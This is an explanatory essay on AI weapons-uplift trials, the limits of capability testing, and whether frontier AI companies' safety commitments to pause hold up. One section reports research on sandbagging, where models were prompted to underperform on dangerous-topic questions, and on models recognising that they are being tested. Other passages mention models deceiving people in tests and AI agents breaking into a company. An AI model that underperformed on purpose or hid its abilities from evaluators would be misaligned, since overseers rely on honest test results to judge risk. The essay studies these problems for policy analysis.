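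Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, but the comparison was not quite fair because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was small too. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI, while another 47 with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each.

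AI made no clear difference on one set, a virology design problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key published paper, so nobody needed help finding it. A small choice in a trial's design can remove most of the effect it is meant to measure.

In other trials, participants write a complete plan, which specialists grade. Amazon has run the largest of these, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 527 people with limited education in the relevant sciences and gave them chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. In each field, one group planned with a search engine and another with an unreleased model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Specialists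 graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether AI had helped.

The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The model had to improve some measure of quality by at least a tenth of that measure's scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant both for people who started with the model and for people who revised with it. The model did not meet this standard in biology, which had 139 participants. Yet the graders judged that 19 percent of the AI-assisted biology plans reflected expert-level instruction, nearly twice the level the researchers had set as a warning. A model can apparently give expert-level instruction without making novices' plans much better.

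Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and follow-up tests found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. All this happened before broader deployment, as it should with a proactive trigger. But requiring significance in both comparisons makes false alarms rarer and missed warnings more common, which is probably the wrong trade-off for a danger that a late response could do little about. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the best grades are predictions.

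The choice of control group also matters. When the AI company Reflection tested its Beam model on a small number of novices, it compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model, instead of with the internet alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant. This kind of comparison is a sensible way to find out whether releasing a new model would add to the danger. But if every developer did this, a series of small improvements could raise novices' abilities past a dangerous level without any single trial finding a large effect.

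### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of those trials involved laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial that did. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

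The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the control group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The other results slightly favour AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards to all five tasks, the researchers estimated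 an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial was too small to answer the question because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

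A threshold like Karnofsky's depends on how often people with AI succeed. The best laboratory trial available recorded four successes out of 77, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 13 percent. Karnofsky suggested that a "substantial" chance of producing and releasing a weapon might start at 10 percent. Because that figure falls within the range, the trial could not have shown whether these models reached the threshold, even if its tasks had covered the whole job. The tasks fell far short of that, since they left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

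Forecasters still learned from the result. Beforehand, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the control group to complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

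A later analysis casts doubt on some people's conclusion that the low success rates prove biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which begins with choosing materials on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, 12 of whom went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent.

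Much of the failure happened at a step where the model could have given the right answer but often gave a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

### Decisions made before the evidence was in

Developers had to decide on safeguards before this evidence was available. In May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and announced that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them if the company had not established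 that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons. Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had seen. Anthropic had also run an uplift trial in which, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. Gupta and colleagues list the uplift for Opus 4 as 2.53 times. The result was hard to dismiss, though with groups that small the true figure could be very different.

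Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time, under the older safeguards because its improvement on these tests was smaller.

For Opus 4, Anthropic added filters that read both the user's messages and the model's replies and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, because a thief would have to copy a very large file to steal the weights. Anthropic left open the option of removing these protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors for eleven months.

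OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer on a user's behalf. It treated the system as having "high" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework and turned on the matching safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August.

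### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

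Timing is a severe problem for laboratory trials. According to METR, developers typically have only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and participants received GPT-5 with only two weeks left. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models participants had started with were at least eight months old. A dangerous ability that doubled every four months would have quadrupled by then.

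The trial was harder to staff than to fund. It cost $1.9 million, between METR's figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology questions, but it needed four people working full time for more than a year. METR's post proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models in each, to check whether the quick tests still predict anything useful. Developers would rely on the quick tests between trials. This would work only for releases that a developer can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the filters on a model whose weights it has not released.

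*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Examples can show that a model gives useful advice, but without a control group they can't show how far the same person would have got with a search engine. The laboratory trial began to make that comparison for novices and found less uplift than most experts had expected.

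### Why a test can be wrong

A test may miss a dangerous ability because the people using the model fail to draw it out, which researchers call weak elicitation. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with AI averaged 0.25. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Using AI more did not make people more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra practice of the same kind might not have helped. But an attack needs only one unusually capable or persistent person, and a trial measures the average participant.

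Models also become more useful after release. Other companies may need months to build tools around a new model. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that already reduce some of the errors their participants ran into. A test done before release will miss these gains. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can also train the model further.

Memorised answers cause the opposite error. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may have seen them during training, and a high score could reflect recall instead of skill. People can benefit from published tests too. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public test sets posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using one of the sets early. Keeping questions private reduces this problem but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

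Tests are also often easier than the real task. Amazon's participants did not have to choose a weapon or a target, and the laboratory trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and presented the work as separate tasks. But the trial was harder than real life in other ways. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and had at most 156 hours. The attacker in Karnofsky's example has six months, or about 1,000 hours of full-time work.

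A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that they could prompt leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their general scores up. It is much less clear how often models do anything like this without instructions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". When Anthropic rebuilt one of its cybersecurity incidents as a test, its newer models recognised that it was a simulation.

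There is little public evidence of a model hiding a biological ability in this way. It would be worse than the other errors, because a model that is better at biology is likely to be better at spotting tests too. Uplift trials offer some protection, because a novice asking for help with a real experiment looks much like any other user, while a long list of multiple-choice questions about viruses looks like an exam.

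On balance, the 2025 laboratory trial now seems to understate the danger, because the models have improved and people have had another year to learn how to use them. A low score from that trial is fair evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about those of late 2026.

### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to unclear evidence by switching on their safeguards. This has worked well as protection against a missed warning. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. By then the company had been running and improving its filters for more than a year. METR's post points out that good filters probably take a team of engineers months to build, so a developer that waited for a trial to confirm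 the danger might have had to delay its release or release the model without filters.

The older safeguards also seem to have been weak. Nearly 90 percent of the participants with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of trouble getting past them, and most of those participants used models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released before their precautionary decisions.

The filters sometimes block scientists' legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce these mistakes, while still barring some work in virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the earlier settings had stopped a lot of harmless research. But a developer can loosen a filter in a day, and it learns where to do so by using the filter. Because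 the filters impose a small burden and are easy to reverse, "we cannot rule it out" seems a reasonable standard of evidence for using them.

The same standard is much less persuasive to anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could show its evidence to governments and competitors and ask them to act too. It now concedes that its own uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for industry-wide measures. A sceptical legislator can answer that a company's failure to rule something out proves very little. Until other companies act, an attacker can also use one of their models instead, so the precaution does more to protect the developer from blame than to protect the public.

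This matters more as the safeguards become more demanding. Anthropic could implement the Level 3 measures on its own, but it doubts that it could achieve the strongest security measures without help, citing a RAND report that calls the top standard "currently not possible". Few governments would pay for measures on that scale, or halt development, because test results were unclear.

One remedy is to agree beforehand on how to treat an unclear result. Amazon's researchers wrote down their criteria before collecting any data, so the company could not easily explain away the radiological result. A law could go further and require safeguards whenever a developer fails to show that its model is well below a threshold, so that unclear results would not have to be argued over model by model. But once the easy tests can no longer show this, the rule would cover almost every leading model. It would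 then work much like a licensing requirement, which might be right for biological weapons but would no longer distinguish the dangerous models from the rest.

The tests also have to keep up with the thresholds. Anthropic's next threshold is whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. In September the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short. An outside review by MCNAIR points out that this judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. A controlled trial would be harder still, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no established protocol for judging whether original research has succeeded. METR's post recommends starting to pilot such trials now. The novice trial took more than a year to set up and run, and by the time it reported, its participants would already have considered the models out of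 date.

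## Whether anyone acts when a trigger fires

Even if a test correctly shows that a model has crossed a threshold, someone still has to delay a release, pay for safeguards or stop a training run. This is much harder before a harm than after one. When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, it could cite a company its agents had broken into. A developer that acts on a test result has no such harm to cite, and never will if its safeguards work. Its own experts may disagree about what the result means. It immediately loses sales and part of its lead over competitors to prevent an attack that might never have happened and would mostly have hurt other people.

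Whoever made a rule can often rewrite it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it won't build dams to protect them. Once the houses are there, its best choice is to build the dams. People foresee this and build the houses anyway. A company's promise to pause AI development if its safeguards aren't ready has a similar weakness. The promise is useful in advance because it pushes staff to get the safeguards ready. If the safeguards are late anyway, the promise can no longer serve that purpose, and the company has a strong reason to drop it.

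The record so far fits this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI both turned on biological safeguards in 2025 without conclusive evidence that their models needed them, but filters are a small burden compared with halting development. Anthropic withdrew the promise that could have burdened it the most.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models remained in its policy through several revisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still calls the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

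The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge that risk openly and press the US government to regulate.

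Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or exploit stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

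Anthropic replaced the promise with duties to publish. It keeps a public list of safety goals and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. It completed one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Every three to six months, it must also publish a risk report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

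On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy. An appendix to it contains what is left of the promise to delay. Anthropic must hold back development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and may stop delaying if it loses its lead.
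- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their protections.

Neither duty to delay would apply in what seems the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though a company has that freedom without any policy.

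### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

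Anthropic had also expected that by the time models approached the later thresholds, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company can provide alone. Instead, policymakers turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Unclear test results also made it hard to persuade others to act. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but decided that this would defeat its purpose.

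Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the revision. He had always regarded the 2023 policy as a first version that would change a lot, and had expected company commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation. The political will to slow AI down was much weaker than he had hoped, so he no longer thought that plan was workable, though he did not consider the matter completely settled. He also argued that the old policy had created bad incentives. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would bring the company to a halt, the people interpreting an ambiguous test are under pressure to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

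Suppose five AI developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 percent. If one developer pauses, it falls to 34 percent. If all five pause, it falls to zero. So a lone pause achieves about a sixth of what a joint one would, while the developer that pauses bears the whole burden. That may be a good reason not to pause alone, but a lone pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the other four developers' chances from 10 percent each to more than about 12.3 percent. It might do so if they had been relying on the paused company's safety research or copying its practices, or if its absence gave the most reckless of them the lead. Nobody has good evidence on the size of this effect.

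If only one company pauses, it might prevent almost no misuse, since attackers can switch to another company's model. Anthropic's argument is much more convincing for misuse than for loss of control, where each additional developer adds to the danger.

### A promise that its maker can withdraw

The critics' basic complaint is that a promise to pause under stated conditions isn't a commitment if the company can change the conditions at any time. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't free himself if he changed his mind when he heard the Sirens. Other critics expected Anthropic to adjust the details of its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure itself, and they say that people chose careers because of the promise.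 Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in this, but is surprised by how few specific accounts he has seen of who promised what to whom.

Karnofsky's 2024 paper discusses escape clauses that would let a company stop complying with its commitments if a developer not bound by them was close to building more capable models. Both Karnofsky and his critics cite this passage. Karnofsky says it shows that he never relied on companies pausing unilaterally. His critics say it proves that an exception for competitors is easy to write, so a company that meant its promise to depend on what competitors did should have said so prominently. At least one critic accepts that the passage clears Karnofsky of inconsistency, but not that it clears Anthropic.

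The October 2024 footnote weakens this criticism somewhat, because Anthropic wrote such an exception well before it abandoned the promise. But the footnote said that the company "might" lower its safeguards, which is very different from what its employees were apparently telling people.

Escape clauses have a longer history in arms control. In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, but allowed themselves to exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty did. Japan had refused to sign, and when it also refused to say what it was building, the three countries invoked the clause in 1938 and raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They were right to suspect Japan, whose battleship *Yamato* was far larger than either limit. The clause protected the countries that had kept to the original limit, but using it ended that limit in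 practice. The three countries had to decide without knowing what Japan was building, and an AI company would have the same difficulty judging a rival's unreleased model.

An escape clause is still better than an unrestricted right to amend, because it states in advance what would justify dropping the commitment. METR's wording also requires a public admission, which makes using the clause embarrassing. Anthropic kept part of that idea by requiring its risk reports to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as risky.

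The bigger weakness is how quickly Anthropic can change the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker rule and apply it the same day. Requiring six months' notice before a weaker version took effect would help a good deal, because the company could not drop a safeguard to avoid applying it to a model due next month. Countries that withdraw from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice, which at least gives the others time to respond.

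### Thresholds that people might have written in 2020

Companies can also avoid acting without changing any text, if people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. A proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments" is meant to correct for this. Companies would behave as if they had committed, several years ago, to the conditions a careful person would have written then.

In 2020, for example, such a person might have said that developers should pause if AI systems deceived people, behaved in misaligned ways or pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers have since observed all three behaviours. On this view, developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and companies have put them in place. Under the proposal, a model that only nearly met one of the conditions should still be held back if it looks potentially dangerous,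 even if nobody is certain that it is.

The exercise is a good check on complacency but a poor basis for a rule. Anyone who writes the 2020 conditions today knows which ones AI systems have met and can choose accordingly. People in 2020 might also have been wrong about what was dangerous, because they had little experience of how often models would show crude deception in tests while being too weak to do much harm with it. Safety researchers disagree about a great deal, so requiring their agreement could make a temporary pause indefinite.

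Conditions written down at the time avoid the problem of hindsight. When Anthropic downgraded its threshold for self-copying to a checkpoint in 2024, for example, outsiders could judge its reason against the original text. A public archive of old thresholds, with an explanation each time a company relaxed one, would achieve most of what the retroactive version is meant to achieve. Anthropic's change log is already a partial example.

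### A pause without a rule

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

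He disclosed two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. In the first case, the company waited because its safeguards weren't ready, which is very close to what an if-then commitment would have required.

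The pretraining delay is harder to classify. It came 20 days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, but Amodei presented it as the company holding itself to a higher standard. Version 3.4 also doesn't seem to have required the delay, because it is hard to see how Anthropic could have had clear evidence of a secure lead when Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nobody outside the company can say what would count as enough progress by January.

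Six weeks is also short compared with the time serious safeguards take. A six-week delay covers about a third of one doubling if a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and about 70 percent if it doubles every two months. Amodei considers the delay a real sacrifice in such a close race. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

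Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* had described the opposite scenario, in which a pause costs Anthropic perhaps $2 billion of its value a day and managers look for the cheapest fix that would let them resume. One day's trading proves little, though. Rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend, and investors may react very differently to an open-ended halt than to a six-week delay with a likely end date.

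Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. This could well spread practices that help with recruitment, but it is less likely to spread a long pause, which would give the companies that ignored it a large advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race by trying to lead it, and that the standard it presents as the top is still "woefully inadequate".

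### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs, before release, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing a "critical capability level", and then draws up a response. Under the September 2025 version, it releases a model that has reached such a level only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

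| | What must happen at a threshold | Who decides | How competitors affect the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | It carries out its own plan and reports on the risk; it must delay in only two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | The duty to delay depends on how close they are and how careful they are |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards before release at "High"; a halt to development at "Critical" until adequate standards exist | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
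| Google DeepMind (2025) | A response plan, then an approved safety case before general release | An internal governance body | Adopting the safeguards may depend on whether others do |

OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models is the firmest of these on paper. OpenAI also sets stricter conditions than Google DeepMind for relaxing its requirements in response to a competitor. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce what it is doing, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says only that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on similar action across the field. But at all three companies, the people who can waive the rule work for the company or sit on bodies it set up.

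*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Even a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies specified capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or put a number on how much risk they would tolerate. In July 2025, SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had given Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

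The study grades written frameworks, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score badly and still behave cautiously. Anthropic arguably behaved cautiously in November 2026, under a policy with a weaker promise than the one the study graded. Some of the criteria may also be unrealistic for AI. Nuclear engineers can calculate the chance of a meltdown from decades of data on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI models. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because writing one down requires a decision more than data.

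### Outside evaluators

Giving outsiders access to a company's models and records mainly addresses disputes over evidence. If only the developer has seen the results, sceptics can suspect it of exaggerating and critics of hiding something. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, and they should not depend on AI companies for their survival. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

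Access also makes it harder for a company to ignore a threshold quietly, since an outside evaluator may report it. But an evaluator has no power to stop a training run, and a pause costs the company just as much if METR agrees that it is necessary. The company can still rewrite its policy. It also decides whom to invite, so an evaluator that causes too much trouble may not be invited again. A law that guaranteed access would remove this last problem.

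### Laws that take effect automatically

A law can set a rule that a company can't change on its own, and it imposes the same delay on every developer in the country, so a careful company doesn't fall behind its domestic rivals. How well this works depends on what the law prevents companies from changing. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for violations, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. But the developer can legally withdraw a commitment by changing the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

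Amodei would go further, with legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on computing power because it rewards companies for making their systems safer. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. Otherwise Congress could remove a state's strict trigger by passing a weaker federal one. OpenAI has also published a blueprint for federal rules, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision.

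A regulator that has to decide whether a pause is warranted faces much the same pressures as a company. There are still no victims, the evidence is disputed, and every affected developer can lobby against the decision. American bank regulators had this problem in the 1980s, when they let many failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that the institutions would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", which requires regulators to impose increasingly severe restrictions as a bank's capital falls through a series of fixed levels. Once the bank's tangible equity is down to 2 percent of its assets, the regulator generally has 90 days to close it or put it under new control.

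This left regulators much less room to delay, but it didn't prevent heavy losses when banks began failing in 2008. The Government Accountability Office later attributed this partly to the use of capital as the measure, because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. An automatic AI law would have the same weakness if it relied on a lagging indicator. It would also need a threshold that a court could apply, and current capability tests rarely give results clear enough for that. Legislators could use a simpler measure, such as computing power, but it would sometimes stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

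Laws also take time to pass and to change. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmaking to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. A statute that fixes its thresholds could be out of date within a year, but one that lets an agency update them again gives someone the power to rewrite the rule. A reasonable compromise would be to require a notice period before a threshold is weakened, but not before it is tightened.

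### Treaties with shared thresholds

National laws don't constrain developers abroad. Ortutay reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a year's pause in the United States alone could erase that lead. A treaty that set the same threshold for both countries would directly address the fear of pausing alone. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also calls for countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, since developers could otherwise benefit from whichever government was easiest to convince.

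Countries may not need to wait for a treaty before acting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic rules and then trying to expand them into an international agreement. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less to steal. This probably reduces the disadvantage of acting first but wouldn't eliminate it, because Chinese developers also do their own research.

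A treaty would leave the other problems largely unsolved. The parties could still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold, and they would have even less reason to trust each other's tests than a regulator has to trust a company's. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use much more easily than they can assess what a model can do, so a workable treaty might have to set its threshold in computing power. Governments can also withdraw from a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and other countries failed to prevent it from testing a nuclear weapon more than three years later, in October 2006.
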